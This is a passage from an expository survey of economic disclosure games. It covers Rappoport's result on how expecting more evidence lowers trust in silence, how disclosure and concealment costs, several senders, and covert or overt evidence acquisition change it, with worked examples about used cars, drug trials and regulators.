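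Because the values come in the order 3, 0 and 1, it is hard to see in advance that the action will fall. Merging the types in the order in which they would want to hide makes this easier to see. An entrepreneur whose software is hard to use, and worth 0, wants to pass for one with nothing usable, whose software is worth 3. At equal odds, the pair is worth 1.5 on average. An entrepreneur with a tutorial, whose software is worth 1, wants to pass for a member of this pair. Each merger therefore adds a type worth less than the group it joins, and the effect of the change in odds can be split into two matching steps. First, the pair comes to contain relatively more software that is hard to use, so its average value drops from 1.5 to 1.2, which lowers the action from 1.33 to 1.13. Then the share of entrepreneurs with a tutorial in the pool rises from three ninths to four ninths, which lowers the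 action to 1.11.

If a group isn't downward biased, some closed part of it is worth less than the whole. Moving probability from that part to the rest counts as expecting more evidence, yet it raises the group's value. The result therefore can't be proved for every group, and Theorem 1 depends on such groups never being pools in the receiver-optimal equilibrium.

A large change in belief can also change which types pool together. Rappoport deals with this by moving gradually from the old belief to the new one. Pools lose value along the way, and two pools merge only once their actions are equal, so nobody's action jumps upwards. A type's action also doesn't jump upwards when it leaves a pool. In the car example, a seller with a score of 0.3 hides her report when half of all sellers have one, and gets 0.41. As reports become more common, the silence action falls, reaching 0.3 when about 82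 sellers in 100 have a report. From then on she shows her report and gets 0.3.

### A case where more evidence raises the action

All of this assumes that the players reach the receiver-optimal equilibrium. Rappoport gives a small example, which can be told as a story about a drug company, where another equilibrium reverses the result. The company is worth 0 to an investor if it has no trial results, 10 if it has one successful trial, and −5 if it has a successful trial followed by one that found a dangerous side effect. It is as likely to have both trials as to have only the successful one. If it has both, it can hide the later one or both of them.

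In the receiver-optimal equilibrium, every company with a successful trial shows it and hides any later trial. The investor's action is 2.5 for these companies (the average of 10 and −5) and 0 for a company that shows nothing. Neither action changes if he starts to think trials are more common.

But there is another equilibrium in which no company shows anything. The investor assumes that any company that showed a successful trial would be hiding a side effect, so showing one would get it −5. This assumption is consistent with Bayes' rule because no company shows a trial. His action after silence is the average over all companies, which is 2.5 times the chance that a company has run a trial. If he thinks this chance is 0.8 instead of 0.4, he expects more evidence, but his action *rises* from 1 to 2.

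The pool of all companies isn't downward biased, because a company with no trials can't imitate any of the others and is worth less than the average. The investor would do better to treat that company separately, but he can't, because he is suspicious of any company that shows a trial.

Some of the usual tests for implausible equilibria don't always rule them out. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) describes a trial in which the prosecutor never presents evidence and the jury always acquits. This is unrealistic, but it meets the standard definitions of a perfect equilibrium and a sequential equilibrium, which both require that the players' behaviour still make sense if they occasionally made mistakes.

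### The case for the receiver-optimal equilibrium

Rappoport relies mainly on Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), who argue that people have a slight leaning towards the truth. In their truth-leaning equilibrium, a sender shows all her evidence whenever no other choice would get her more. If the receiver sees evidence he didn't expect, he believes that the sender has exactly what she shows. In Rappoport's setting, this equilibrium leads to the same actions as the receiver-optimal one.

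A leaning towards the truth rules out the outcome in which every drug company stays silent. If an investor takes an unexpected successful trial at face value, a company that shows one gets 10, so companies with a successful trial no longer stay silent. In the witness example, the same leaning leaves the action at 0.37 but changes what the prosecutors present. A prosecutor with only A's sighting now presents it. A prosecutor with both sightings presents A's sighting alone with probability 7/11 and nothing otherwise, which keeps the action at 0.37 after either choice.

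Hart, Kremer and Perry derive these conditions from a game in which telling the whole truth brings a tiny reward. They also show that if there is a small chance that the sender is honest, the game has only one equilibrium outcome, which approaches the receiver-optimal one as that chance shrinks. An honest company with one successful trial would show it, so the investor could no longer assume that every company that shows a success is hiding a side effect.

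Sher (2011) and Hart, Kremer and Perry show that if the receiver could commit in advance to a response to each piece of evidence, he would do no better than in the receiver-optimal equilibrium. With squared losses, his problem under commitment is what statisticians call isotonic regression. He chooses the actions closest to what each type is worth, without giving any type less than he gives any type it can imitate. For companies worth 0, 10 and −5, his best actions are 0, 2.5 and 2.5, the same as in equilibrium without commitment.

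*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* starts from the senders' interests, whereas the earlier arguments consider the receiver's interests or a leaning towards honesty. Suppose a group of sender types could announce that they will all switch to a new plan. The announcement is credible if every type in the group would gain when the receiver believes it, and no type outside the group that would also gain can produce the same evidence. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group can make a credible announcement.

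Suppose every drug company is silent and the investor's action is 1. The companies with a successful trial could announce that they will all show it, and a company without one couldn't join them. The investor would respond with 2.5, so every company with a successful trial would gain, including those that are hiding a side effect. Universal silence therefore fails the test. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* proves that in games of this kind every truth-leaning equilibrium passes, and that the receiver's actions in it are the only ones that pass, unless two different groups of types are worth exactly the same.

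### Where the case is weaker

The same paper gives an example in which the receiver-optimal equilibrium is hard to believe. A centrist politician who wants to be re-elected learns whether the country needs a left-wing or a right-wing leader, and can prove it or stay silent. Voters get a payoff of 1 from the challenger the country needs, 0 from the other challenger and 0.9 from the politician. If voters learned nothing from his silence, they would re-elect him, so he wants to stay silent whatever he has learned. In the receiver-optimal equilibrium, which is the one voters like best, they always find out which challenger they need, but only if they treat his silence as strong evidence for one particular side, although he has the same reason to be silent in both cases. The only coalition-proof outcome is that he stays silent and wins.

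This example lies outside Rappoport's model, in which the sender always wants a higher action and the receiver's best action moves along a single line. The politician instead does best when voters are unsure which way to go. So the example doesn't undermine Theorem 1, but it suggests that we shouldn't assume the receiver-optimal equilibrium in every disclosure game.

Jiang's objection applies to many ordinary decisions. Rappoport's receiver can adjust his action by any amount, but a jury can only convict or acquit, and a bank can only grant or refuse a loan. Jiang considers an aircraft manufacturer that wants the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to approve a new design, which is equally likely to be good or bad. A bad design produces bad evidence, such as failures in test flights, with probability two-thirds, and a good one never does. The FAA gains 1 from approving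 a good design and loses 2 from approving a bad one, so it approves only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the design is good.

If the manufacturer always disclosed bad evidence, the FAA would be 75% sure that a silent manufacturer's design was good, and would approve it. The manufacturer would then want to hide bad evidence. If it always hid the evidence, the FAA would be only 50% sure and would reject the design. In every equilibrium, the manufacturer hides bad evidence at least a quarter of the time and the FAA rejects every design. But then hiding gains the manufacturer nothing, so a manufacturer that leans towards the truth would disclose. The FAA would then approve silent manufacturers' designs again, so no truth-leaning equilibrium exists.

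Jiang solves the problem by making the manufacturer slightly unsure how lenient the FAA is. Hiding bad evidence then brings some chance of approval, so the manufacturer always hides it. As the uncertainty shrinks to nothing, the FAA remains 50% sure after silence that the design is safe, and ends up rejecting it. Jiang calls the result a purifiable equilibrium and proves that one always exists. A tiny reward for telling the truth, which is how Hart, Kremer and Perry justified their conditions, leads to a different equilibrium, in which the manufacturer hides bad evidence a quarter of the time and the FAA is two-thirds sure after silence.

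In a purifiable equilibrium, the receiver's beliefs depend on what evidence the sender might have and how likely it is, not on the receiver's payoffs. They are therefore the same beliefs that a receiver who could fine-tune her action would hold, so Theorem 1 applies to them. Suppose a manufacturer that truly has no evidence has a good design 75% of the time. After silence, the FAA approves if it thinks the chance that the manufacturer has bad evidence is below one in nine, and rejects if it thinks the chance is higher. Ties aside, expecting more evidence can turn an approval into a rejection, but not a rejection into an approval.

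## When disclosing or concealing is costly

Rappoport's theorem is about evidence that costs nothing to show. In practice, a company may have to pay lawyers to sort and redact its documents, and what it publishes may help its competitors. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983) built models in which the sender pays a fixed cost to disclose. She may then stay silent even with good evidence, if it is not good enough to justify the cost.

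### Paying to show evidence

Suppose every car seller has a report and pays 0.2 if she shows it. A seller with a score of q gets q − 0.2 if she shows her report and the silence action, a, if she doesn't, so she shows it when q is above a + 0.2. The silent sellers' scores run from 0 to a + 0.2, so their average is (a + 0.2)/2. Setting a equal to this average gives a silence action of 0.2 and a disclosure threshold of 0.4. Unravelling stops with four sellers in ten silent. For a seller with a score of 0.3, showing the report would raise her offer by 0.1 but cost her 0.2.

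Jovanovic concluded that when disclosure is costly, sellers disclose too much. In the example, six sellers in ten pay the fee, which comes to 0.12 per seller across the whole market. The buyer's offers average 0.5 whatever the sellers show, so sellers as a group gain nothing from the fees. Each seller who pays separates herself from worse cars, and in doing so lowers the offer to those who stay silent. Jovanovic recommended that governments subsidise sales without disclosure, and found no support for compulsory disclosure. Compulsion would make the other four sellers in ten pay as well, whereas Grossman had thought it merely unnecessary. Jovanovic warned that his results seemed to depend on special features of his model, in particular that sellers cannot lie.

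In the Dye model, only a fraction p of sellers have a report. Let c be the cost of showing one, and t = a + c the threshold. The silence action is again the average over the silent group, but sellers now hide scores up to t instead of a:

a = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

If we replace t with a + c and multiply out, the terms that contain both a and c cancel:

p a² + 2(1 − p) a − (1 − p) − p c² = 0

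The positive solution is

a = [−(1 − p) + √((1 − p) + p²c²)] / p

When c is zero, this is the formula for free disclosure. It holds as long as the threshold lies between 0 and 1, which here means a cost below 0.5. At higher costs nobody shows a report, and a silent seller gets 0.5, the average for all cars.

| Chance that the seller has a report (p) | Silence action, free disclosure | Silence action, cost of 0.2 | Threshold if showing costs 0.2 | Threshold if hiding costs 0.2 |
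|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

The third column falls from top to bottom, so a buyer who expects more evidence still trusts silence less. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the silence action drops from 0.43 to 0.29. Kartik and colleagues prove this for any distribution of scores, but a disclosure cost can create several equilibria, so their result compares the ones with the highest thresholds or the ones with the lowest. The reasoning for free disclosure still applies, because cars with hidden reports are worth less on average than cars without reports, even if some of the hidden reports are fairly good.

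In each row, the cost of disclosing makes buyers less sceptical of a silent seller. The effect is largest when nearly every seller has a report, because the cost is then almost the only innocent reason for silence. When 99 of every 100 sellers have a report, a silent seller gets 0.21 with the cost and 0.09 without it.

When half of all sellers have a report, a disclosure cost of 0.2 raises the chance that a missing report is a hidden one from 29% to 39%. The buyer recognises this but still offers more to a seller who shows no report, because the extra hidden reports have scores between 0.41 and 0.63. When evidence is free to show, a stronger suspicion of hiding goes with a lower offer, but a disclosure cost can raise both.

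### Paying to hide evidence

Concealment can be costly too. In January 2015, the American road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for not reporting hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Kartik and colleagues give this example, and also count damage to the sender's reputation and her discomfort at hiding something as costs.

Suppose that showing a report is free, but a seller who hides one expects to lose 0.2. A seller who has no report loses nothing. A seller with a report now hides her score only if it is below a − 0.2. This replaces 0.2 with −0.2 in the earlier calculation, but the silence action stays the same because the formula contains only the square of the cost. Disclosure is much higher, however. When half of all sellers have a report, those who do show every score above 0.23, or 77% of reports, compared with scores above 0.63, or 37% of reports, when showing costs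 0.2.

The silence action is the same whether showing or hiding is costly because of the sellers with scores between 0.23 and 0.63. They stay silent if showing is costly and disclose if hiding is costly. Their average score is 0.43, which equals the silence action, so including them in the silent group doesn't change its average. This exact match depends on all scores being equally likely. But either cost raises the silence action under any distribution, because the silent group's average is lowest at the free-disclosure threshold. A disclosure cost raises that average by adding fairly good cars to the group, and a concealment cost raises it by removing bad ones.

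The buyer is better off when concealing is costly. If nine sellers in ten have a report, his average squared error is 0.018 when concealing costs 0.2, 0.019 when concealing and disclosing are both free, and 0.023 when disclosing costs 0.2.

Many senders face both costs, and their decisions depend on the difference between them. A seller who must pay 0.2 to show a report and expects to lose 0.2 if she hides it has the same threshold as one who faces neither cost. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, study companies whose value changes over time and whose shareholders may sue if they fail to disclose bad news. The risk of a lawsuit crowds out disclosures of good news, because when companies with bad news come forward, investors think better of companies that stay silent, and a company with good news has less reason to pay to publish it. Marinovic and Varas argue that stricter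 law may therefore be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly information that companies would rather keep from competitors.

### How a disclosure cost can reverse the theorem

In the Dye model with costs, expecting more evidence always lowers the silence action. Rappoport's theorem covers many other changes in belief, but a disclosure cost can reverse its conclusion for some of them. The following example is not from a published paper, but readers can check it with simple arithmetic.

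A sender with no evidence is worth 5 to the receiver, one with bad evidence is worth 0, and one with good evidence is worth 10. Showing evidence costs 8, so a sender with good evidence would be left with 2 if she showed it. Silence always gets her more, because even if only the other two types stayed silent, their average would be 2.5. The only equilibrium is therefore for everyone to stay silent.

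| Chance of no evidence, bad evidence and good evidence | Silence action if showing is free | Silence action if showing costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 2.5 | 7 |

A receiver who moves from the first row to the second expects more evidence by Rappoport's definition, because the ratio of good evidence to no evidence triples while the ratio of bad evidence to no evidence stays the same. If showing evidence is free, the silence action stays at 2.5, as the theorem allows. If showing evidence costs 8, the silence action rises from 5 to 7.

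The proof of the theorem relies on every pool being downward biased, meaning that no closed part of it is worth less than the whole. The pool of all three types is not downward biased when the types are equally likely. The senders with no evidence and bad evidence form a closed part, because neither can pass for a sender with good evidence, and they are worth 2.5 on average while the pool is worth 5. If showing evidence were free, the receiver would split this pool by offering 10 to anyone who showed good evidence. He can make the same offer here, but showing the evidence costs the sender 8 and gains him only 5, so the pool survives. The pool's value rises when the receiver thinks good evidence is more common.

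In the software example, the investor's optimism didn't improve his opinion of silent entrepreneurs, because entrepreneurs with good reviews showed them. But at a cost of 8, silence conveys no information, so a receiver who starts out optimistic stays just as optimistic about a silent sender.

A concealment cost doesn't cause this problem, at least when the sender can only show everything or nothing and the receiver's action is an average. Let v₀ be the worth of a sender with no evidence, v(t) the worth of type t, and r(t) the odds of type t against no evidence. The silence action then solves

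v₀ − a = sum of r(t) × (a − v(t)), over all types t that hide their evidence.

If hiding is free or costly, every type that hides is worth less than a, so every term on the right-hand side is positive. When the receiver expects more evidence, none of the odds r(t) falls. When they rise, the right-hand side grows, and a has to fall to restore the balance. If showing is costly, some types worth more than a also hide. Their terms are negative, so when their odds rise, a can rise too. In the example, the equation is initially 5 − a = a + (a − 10), which gives a = 5. After the change, it is 5 − a = a + 3(a − 10), which gives a = 7.

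The change in belief doesn't have to favour good evidence over bad. In the car example, suppose that showing a report costs 0.9, so nobody does it. Suppose also that cars with reports are still worth 0.5 on average, but cars without them are worth only 0.3, perhaps because careless owners skip inspections. A silent seller then gets 0.40 if half of all sellers have a report, and 0.48 if nine in ten do. This can't happen in the usual Dye model, which assumes that whether a car has a report is unrelated to its quality.

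### Several equilibria, and costs that vary

Suppose showing evidence costs 6 in the three-type example, and the three types are equally likely. A sender with good evidence gets 4, after the cost, if she shows it. If the receiver expects her to show it, silence gets her only 2.5, so she shows it. If he expects her to hide it, silence gets her 5, so she hides it. Both outcomes are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, she hides it half the time. The receiver's action after silence is then 4, so she is indifferent between showing and hiding.

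Oddly, a higher cost increases disclosure in this last equilibrium. If the cost rises to 6.5, showing leaves her with 3.5, so the action after silence must also be 3.5. That requires fewer senders with good evidence to stay silent, so the share who show it must rise from 50% to 69%.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, find the same pattern in a market where companies come from two groups, one usually worth more than the other. With a fixed disclosure cost of 3, the share price of a silent company can be about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8, and in the middle equilibrium a higher cost leads to more disclosure. They argue that the market will settle on the highest price. Suppose investors pay 2.9 for silent companies. A company could ask them to treat it as they would in the equilibrium with a price of 5.8. The companies that would gain from being believed are exactly the ones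 that stay silent in that equilibrium, so investors would be right to believe it. In the highest-price equilibrium, a higher cost never increases disclosure.

Rappoport selects the equilibrium that is best for the receiver. With a disclosure cost in the Dye model, this is the one with the lowest silence action, because more senders show their evidence. In the three-type example with a cost of 6, changing the types' probabilities from equal to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 leaves the lowest silence action at 2.5, so the theorem's conclusion holds, but raises the highest from 5 to 7. So when the disclosure cost is moderate, the equilibrium people play may determine whether more expected evidence can raise trust in silence. At a cost of 8, there is only one equilibrium.

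The main purpose of Bertomeu and colleagues' paper is to let the cost vary from company to company. Each manager knows what disclosure would cost her company, but investors don't. If P is the price of a silent company, x a company's value and c its cost, the manager discloses when x − c is at least P, and the price solves

P = the average of x over all companies with x < P + c.

If every company has the same disclosure cost, the model reduces to that of Jovanovic and Verrecchia. If each company's cost is either zero or infinite, it reduces to the Dye model, because a company with an infinite cost never discloses, just like a company with no evidence. A negative cost represents a penalty for hiding evidence.

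In these terms, a rise in Dye's p is a fall in costs, because some companies go from an infinite disclosure cost to none. If costs generally fall while company values stay the same, the highest equilibrium price of a silent company falls or stays the same. (The precise condition also limits how costs may be related to value.) Investors who think disclosure costs have fallen therefore trust silence less. The three-type example doesn't contradict this, because the receiver there changed his mind about how good the senders were, not about their disclosure costs.

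Varying costs also explain why companies disclose bad news. With one fixed cost, or in the Dye model, nobody shows evidence below a certain threshold, but many earnings forecasts by managers fall below what analysts expect. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to 19,060 yearly observations of companies, measuring everything in standard deviations of the gap between actual earnings and analysts' forecasts. They estimate an average disclosure cost of 1.8, with a standard deviation of 4.0. About a third of the observations therefore have a negative cost, which means the manager would prefer to disclose even if investors responded to silence and disclosure alike. They also estimate that investors lower their expectations by only 0.11 when a company stays silent. These estimates assume that a company's cost is unrelated to its news. If the two are related, the same data fit a range of costs,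 and Bertomeu and colleagues can't tell which is right.

A positive cost doesn't always stop unravelling. It does in the car example, because no score is below zero. As the threshold falls, the gap between the worst sellers who still disclose and the average of the silent group shrinks until it no longer exceeds the cost of disclosing. But suppose companies' losses have no upper limit and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The average loss among companies that have lost more than a given amount is then always 1 higher than that amount. A company at the threshold therefore always gains 1 by disclosing, because this separates it from companies with larger losses. If disclosure costs less than 1, companies keep disclosing however bad their news is.

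### When investors misread what they see

The models so far assume that the receiver understands the evidence perfectly. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, suppose instead that a company knows its own value, but investors who read its disclosure see that value plus random noise. The company must decide whether to pay for disclosure before it knows how investors will read what it discloses.

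The noise helps the worst company that discloses. Investors know that companies below the threshold stay silent, so they can only mistake this company for a better one, and on average they pay more than it is worth. This can make disclosure worthwhile for companies that would otherwise stay silent to avoid the cost. Bertomeu and colleagues show that if values follow a normal distribution, every company discloses when the cost is below a certain positive level. Above that level there are two equilibria, one with low disclosure and one with high disclosure. As the cost rises, disclosure falls in the low-disclosure equilibrium and rises in the high-disclosure one.

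The reason is easier to see in the extreme case, where there is so much noise that investors learn only whether a company has paid. Suppose company values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A company pays if the average value of companies that pay exceeds the average value of those that don't by more than the cost.

| Share of companies that disclose | Average value of those that disclose | Average value of those that don't | Gap |
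|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.06 | −2.37 | 2.43 |
| 84% | 0.29 | −1.53 | 1.81 |
| 50% | 0.80 | −0.80 | 1.60 |
| 16% | 1.53 | −0.29 | 1.81 |
| 2% | 2.37 | −0.06 | 2.43 |

The gap is never smaller than 1.60, so every company pays to disclose if the cost is lower than that. At a cost of 1.81, the gap equals the cost when either 84% or 16% of companies disclose. If the cost rises to 2.43, the gap has to widen to match it. When most companies disclose, the gap can widen only if the silent group becomes smaller and worse, so the share that discloses rises from 84% to 98%. In the other equilibrium, the share falls from 16% to 2%.

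The equilibrium with more disclosure looks fragile. If investors expected slightly more than 84% of companies to pay a cost of 1.81, the gap would exceed the cost and all the others would want to pay too. The middle equilibrium in the three-type example has the same weakness. Bertomeu and colleagues do not say which of their two equilibria a market would reach. They point out that companies prefer the one with less disclosure, while truth-leaning arguments like Rappoport's tend to support the one with more. They suggest that having two equilibria may explain why researchers find no consistent relationship between how much companies disclose and how costly disclosure seems to be.

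The result also depends on how low a company's value can be. Normally distributed values have no lower limit, so investors' opinion of a silent company can always get worse. If values have a lower and an upper limit, a high enough cost ends all disclosure, and raising the cost can increase disclosure only over a middle range, if at all. In the car example, if every seller has a report and the buyer learns only whether she paid to show it, the gap is 0.5 at every threshold. All sellers pay if the cost is below 0.5 and none do if it is above, so raising the cost never increases disclosure.

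### More than one sender

A receiver can often hear from several senders, such as the two sides in a lawsuit. Kartik and colleagues ask whether a second sender makes the first more forthcoming. They assume that the senders' pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, and that each sender's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the receiver's belief.

If showing and hiding are both free, the second sender doesn't affect what the first one discloses. If either is costly, the second sender's effect depends on what a sender at the threshold thinks of the receiver's belief. Suppose the score in a mechanic's report is the probability that the car is sound. A sound car is worth 1, and any other car is worth nothing. The earlier calculations still apply. Now suppose the previous owner may also have evidence about the car.

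If showing a report costs 0.2 and half of all sellers have one, a seller with a score of 0.63 is just willing to show it, since silence would leave the buyer's estimate at 0.43. She thinks that estimate is too low and expects the previous owner's evidence, on average, to raise it towards the truth. This makes silence more attractive, so she hides the report. If hiding the report costs 0.2 instead, the seller who is just willing to show it has a score of 0.23, and silence again leaves the buyer's estimate at 0.43. She knows this is too high and expects the previous owner's evidence to lower it, so she shows the report.

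Disclosures are strategic substitutes when disclosing is costly, because each sender discloses less if the other discloses more. They are strategic complements when concealing is costly, because each sender then discloses more if the other does. This holds whether the previous owner wants the buyer to think well or badly of the car, because the seller expects only that his evidence will correct the buyer's mistake.

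These results also imply that when a receiver expects more evidence from one sender, he has reason to think better of other senders' silence, though he may think worse of that sender's. If hiding is costly, each of the other senders hides fewer bad reports. If showing is costly, each hides more reports, but the extra ones are better than the average of the cases in which she stays silent.

With a concealment cost, the receiver always gains from hearing a second sender, who brings his own evidence and makes the first more open. With a disclosure cost, the second sender still brings evidence but makes the first less open, so the receiver can lose. Kartik and colleagues give an example, retold here as a lawsuit. A judge must estimate the probability that the defendant is liable, which is 0.5 before any evidence. The claimant has evidence with probability 0.8, and presenting it costs her 0.36.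 If she has evidence, it is conclusive 30% of the time, and otherwise it puts the probability of liability at either 0.7 or 0.3.

If the judge hears only the claimant, she presents her evidence when it is conclusive in her favour or puts the probability at 0.7. In the second case, presenting it leaves her with 0.34 after the cost, whereas silence would leave her with the judge's estimate of 0.31. The judge's average squared error is 0.1864.

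Now suppose the defendant can present evidence too, with the same odds and at the same cost. In the only equilibrium, each side presents evidence only if it is conclusive. The claimant with evidence of 0.7 now expects to get 0.46 on average by staying silent, so she no longer presents it. The judge's average squared error rises to 0.19, so adding a second, opposed source of evidence leaves the judge slightly less informed.

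Raising the cost of disclosure can reverse the increase in the judge's error. If the cost rises from 0.36 to 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which the defendant presents nothing. In that equilibrium, the claimant goes back to presenting evidence of 0.7, and the judge's error returns to 0.1864. A receiver may also do better to turn down free information. If the judge could consult an outside source of limited quality at no cost, the claimant would have less reason to pay to present her own evidence, and the judge might learn less overall.

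The results depend on both assumptions about the senders. If two senders hold copies of the same document, their evidence isn't independent. Kartik and colleagues show that opposed senders then each disclose less than they would alone, even if disclosing and concealing are free, while senders on the same side each disclose more. If a sender's payoff isn't proportional to the receiver's belief, a disclosure cost can turn disclosures into complements, and a concealment cost can turn them into substitutes.

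## When producing evidence is costly

So far, chance has decided which sellers have a report. Usually, though, a seller has one because she paid a mechanic to inspect her car, hoping that the result would raise her price. Economists call this fee an acquisition cost. She pays it before she knows the score and doesn't get it back if she hides the result.

When sellers have to pay for evidence, the buyer must work out how many of them bought a test. That depends on what he offers a seller who shows nothing. This offer therefore both affects how much evidence sellers hold and depends on it.

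### What a secret test is worth

Suppose no seller knows the quality of her car, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A test would reveal it exactly. The buyer can't see whether she has had the car tested, so the testing is covert. (If he could see it, the testing would be overt.) A seller who hasn't tested can't prove that she hasn't. Each seller's cost of testing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to K. Showing a result is free.

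Let a be the silence action. A seller who doesn't test gets a. A seller who tests gains nothing if the score is below a, because she hides it. With probability 1 − a the score is higher, and she then gets (1 + a)/2 on average, which is (1 − a)/2 more than silence would earn. Her expected gain from testing is therefore

(1 − a) × (1 − a)/2 = (1 − a)²/2

She tests if her cost is lower than this. The share of sellers who test is

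p = (1 − a)²/(2K), or 1 if that is more than 1.

The buyer's offer depends on p as it did in the Dye model, so a = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). In equilibrium, both equations hold.

A seller gains more from testing when the buyer expects more sellers to test. If the buyer thinks nobody tests, a silent seller gets 0.5 and a test is worth 0.125 to a seller. If the buyer thinks everybody tests, a silent seller gets nothing and a test is worth 0.5.

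| Highest test cost (K) | Equilibrium in which only some sellers test | Equilibrium in which all sellers test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% test, silence earns 0.48 | None |
| 0.4 | 40% test, silence earns 0.44 | Silence earns 0 |
| 0.3 | 68% test, silence earns 0.36 | Silence earns 0 |
| 0.25 | None | Silence earns 0 |

Cheaper tests make the buyer more sceptical of a seller who shows no report. When tests cost up to 1, a missing report usually means that the seller never had the car tested. When they cost no more than 0.25, every seller tests, and the buyer takes a missing report as proof that the car is worthless.

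### Scepticism that sustains itself

At K = 0.4, the same cars, test and costs give two stable equilibria. If the buyer expects 40% of sellers to test, he offers 0.44 after silence. A test is then worth 0.16, and 40% of sellers have a cost below that, so 40% test, as he expected. If he expects every seller to test, he offers nothing after silence. A test is then worth 0.5, more than it costs any seller, so they all test, again as he expected.

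Rappoport's theorem shows that a receiver who expects more evidence takes a lower action after silence. When evidence is costly to produce, that lower action also gives the sender a reason to produce the evidence the receiver expects, which in turn supports the receiver's expectation.

How far the buyer's expectation must fall to end extreme scepticism depends on the cost of a test. At K = 0.4 there is also an unstable equilibrium in which 98% of sellers test. If the buyer expects 97% to test, only 91% find it worthwhile. If he lowers his expectation to 91%, even fewer do, and as he keeps revising it, the share who test falls to 40%. At K = 0.3, the share rises to 100% if he starts by expecting more than 82% to test.

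A gradual fall in costs can also cause a sudden jump in testing. As K falls from 1 to 0.296, the share of sellers who test rises smoothly to three-quarters, and the silence action falls to one-third. Below 0.296, the equilibrium with partial testing disappears, all sellers test, and the silence action drops to zero. If costs then rise again, universal testing can continue until K passes 0.5.

Testing makes sellers worse off on average. The buyer's offers average 0.5 in every equilibrium, so tests only move money from sellers with bad cars to sellers with good ones. At K = 0.4, sellers keep 0.47 on average after test costs if 40% of them test, and 0.30 if they all do. Every seller, whatever her test cost, expects to keep more in the equilibrium with less testing.

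In *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, Pavan and Tirole (2023) find the same pattern in contract negotiations, where one party can secretly investigate whether a standard contract suits the deal. They call it expectation conformity, because each party tends to investigate as hard as the other expects. In their model, the pattern arises only if the investigating party stands to lose relatively more from an unsuitable contract. That party is always better off in the equilibrium with the least investigation.

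Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, worked out the case in which a test costs every firm the same. All firms test if the cost is below 1/8, and none do if it is above 1/2. In between, either all firms test or none do, and an equilibrium in which only some test is unstable. Partial testing is stable in the car example because costs differ between sellers. Golding concluded that when quality is fixed, firms never test too little and may test too much. If consumers dislike risk, a test has some value to society, but when no other firm tests, a firm's private gain from testing exceeds that value by 1/8.

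### Tests the buyer can see

Suppose the buyer can see whether a seller has had her car tested, but not the result. Sellers who have tested can't claim to have no result, so unravelling forces them to show their scores, which average 0.5. A seller who hasn't tested also gets 0.5. Testing therefore gains her nothing on average, and no seller with a positive cost does it. The buyer learns nothing about the cars, whereas at K = 0.4 a buyer who couldn't see who had tested would see reports on at least 22% of them.

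Making the test unreliable doesn't change this. A seller whose test visibly took place could then hide a bad score by claiming the test had failed, but the buyer would allow for that, and his offers to tested sellers would still average 0.5.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) prove a much more general version in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*. Their sender can design any test, with more informative tests costing more, and then chooses whether to pay a fee to have the result certified. The receiver's action is the quality he expects, and the sender's payoff rises in proportion to it. If testing is overt, the only equilibrium is for the sender to learn nothing and disclose nothing. She benefits from committing to stay ignorant, and overt testing lets her do so. If testing is covert and cheap enough, she can't keep that commitment and runs a test. The receiver therefore never prefers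 overt testing, and he strictly prefers covert testing whenever it leads her to learn something.

This conclusion depends on the sender's payoff rising in proportion to the receiver's belief. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) gives an example where it doesn't. A project is either good or bad, and the receiver initially thinks it has a 25% chance of being good. The sender gets 0 if the receiver's final belief that the project is good is below 40%, 1 if it is between 40% and 80%, and 3 if it reaches 80%. Learning is free.

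If the receiver can see the test, the sender chooses one that leaves the receiver's belief at either 0 or 80%. His beliefs have to average 25%, so he reaches 80% about 31% of the time. The sender gets 0.94 on average, whereas she would get nothing without a test.

Now suppose the test is covert, and the sender can obtain only a certificate proving that the chance is at least 50%. If the receiver took the certificate to mean an 80% chance, the sender would secretly switch to an easier test that earned it more often. He can't detect the switch, so he has to assume that a certificate means exactly 50%, the lowest chance consistent with it. She then chooses a test that produces a certificate half the time, and gets 0.5 on average. The receiver also learns less than he would from the overt test. In this example both sides do better with overt testing, contrary to Whitmeyer and Zhang's result.

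Escudé shows that this maximal scepticism holds generally when learning is free and covert and the sender never loses from a higher belief. The main condition is that the sender has some message that, even read in the least favourable way, would earn her more than the receiver's initial belief does. In every equilibrium, the receiver then reads every message that way and learns everything she has learned. Milgrom's buyer was just as sceptical, but because he assumed that a seller with better evidence would have shown it. Escudé's receiver instead assumes that the sender looked for the weakest evidence that would earn the certificate.

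A sender who faces this much scepticism can gain from a stricter standard. If Escudé's sender could also get a certificate that required a 90% chance, she would earn it 28% of the time and get 0.83 on average, up from 0.5. The receiver does best when the sender can prove only that the project is certainly good. She then has to find out everything, and in equilibrium she reveals it.

### Why a free certificate can be worse than an expensive one

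When senders already have evidence, a fee for showing it can only reduce what the receiver sees. But Whitmeyer and Zhang find that when senders have to produce the evidence, and do so covertly, the receiver prefers a positive certification cost to none.

Suppose certification is free and the sender gets a if she stays silent. Since finer information costs more, she learns at most two kinds of news, one that she certifies and one that she hides. If the receiver interprets silence correctly, the expected quality given the hidden news must equal a. But then the sender would do better to learn slightly more. She would certify the extra news if it were good, getting more than a, and hide it if it were bad, still getting a. This gain outweighs the cost of a little extra information, so this can't be an equilibrium.

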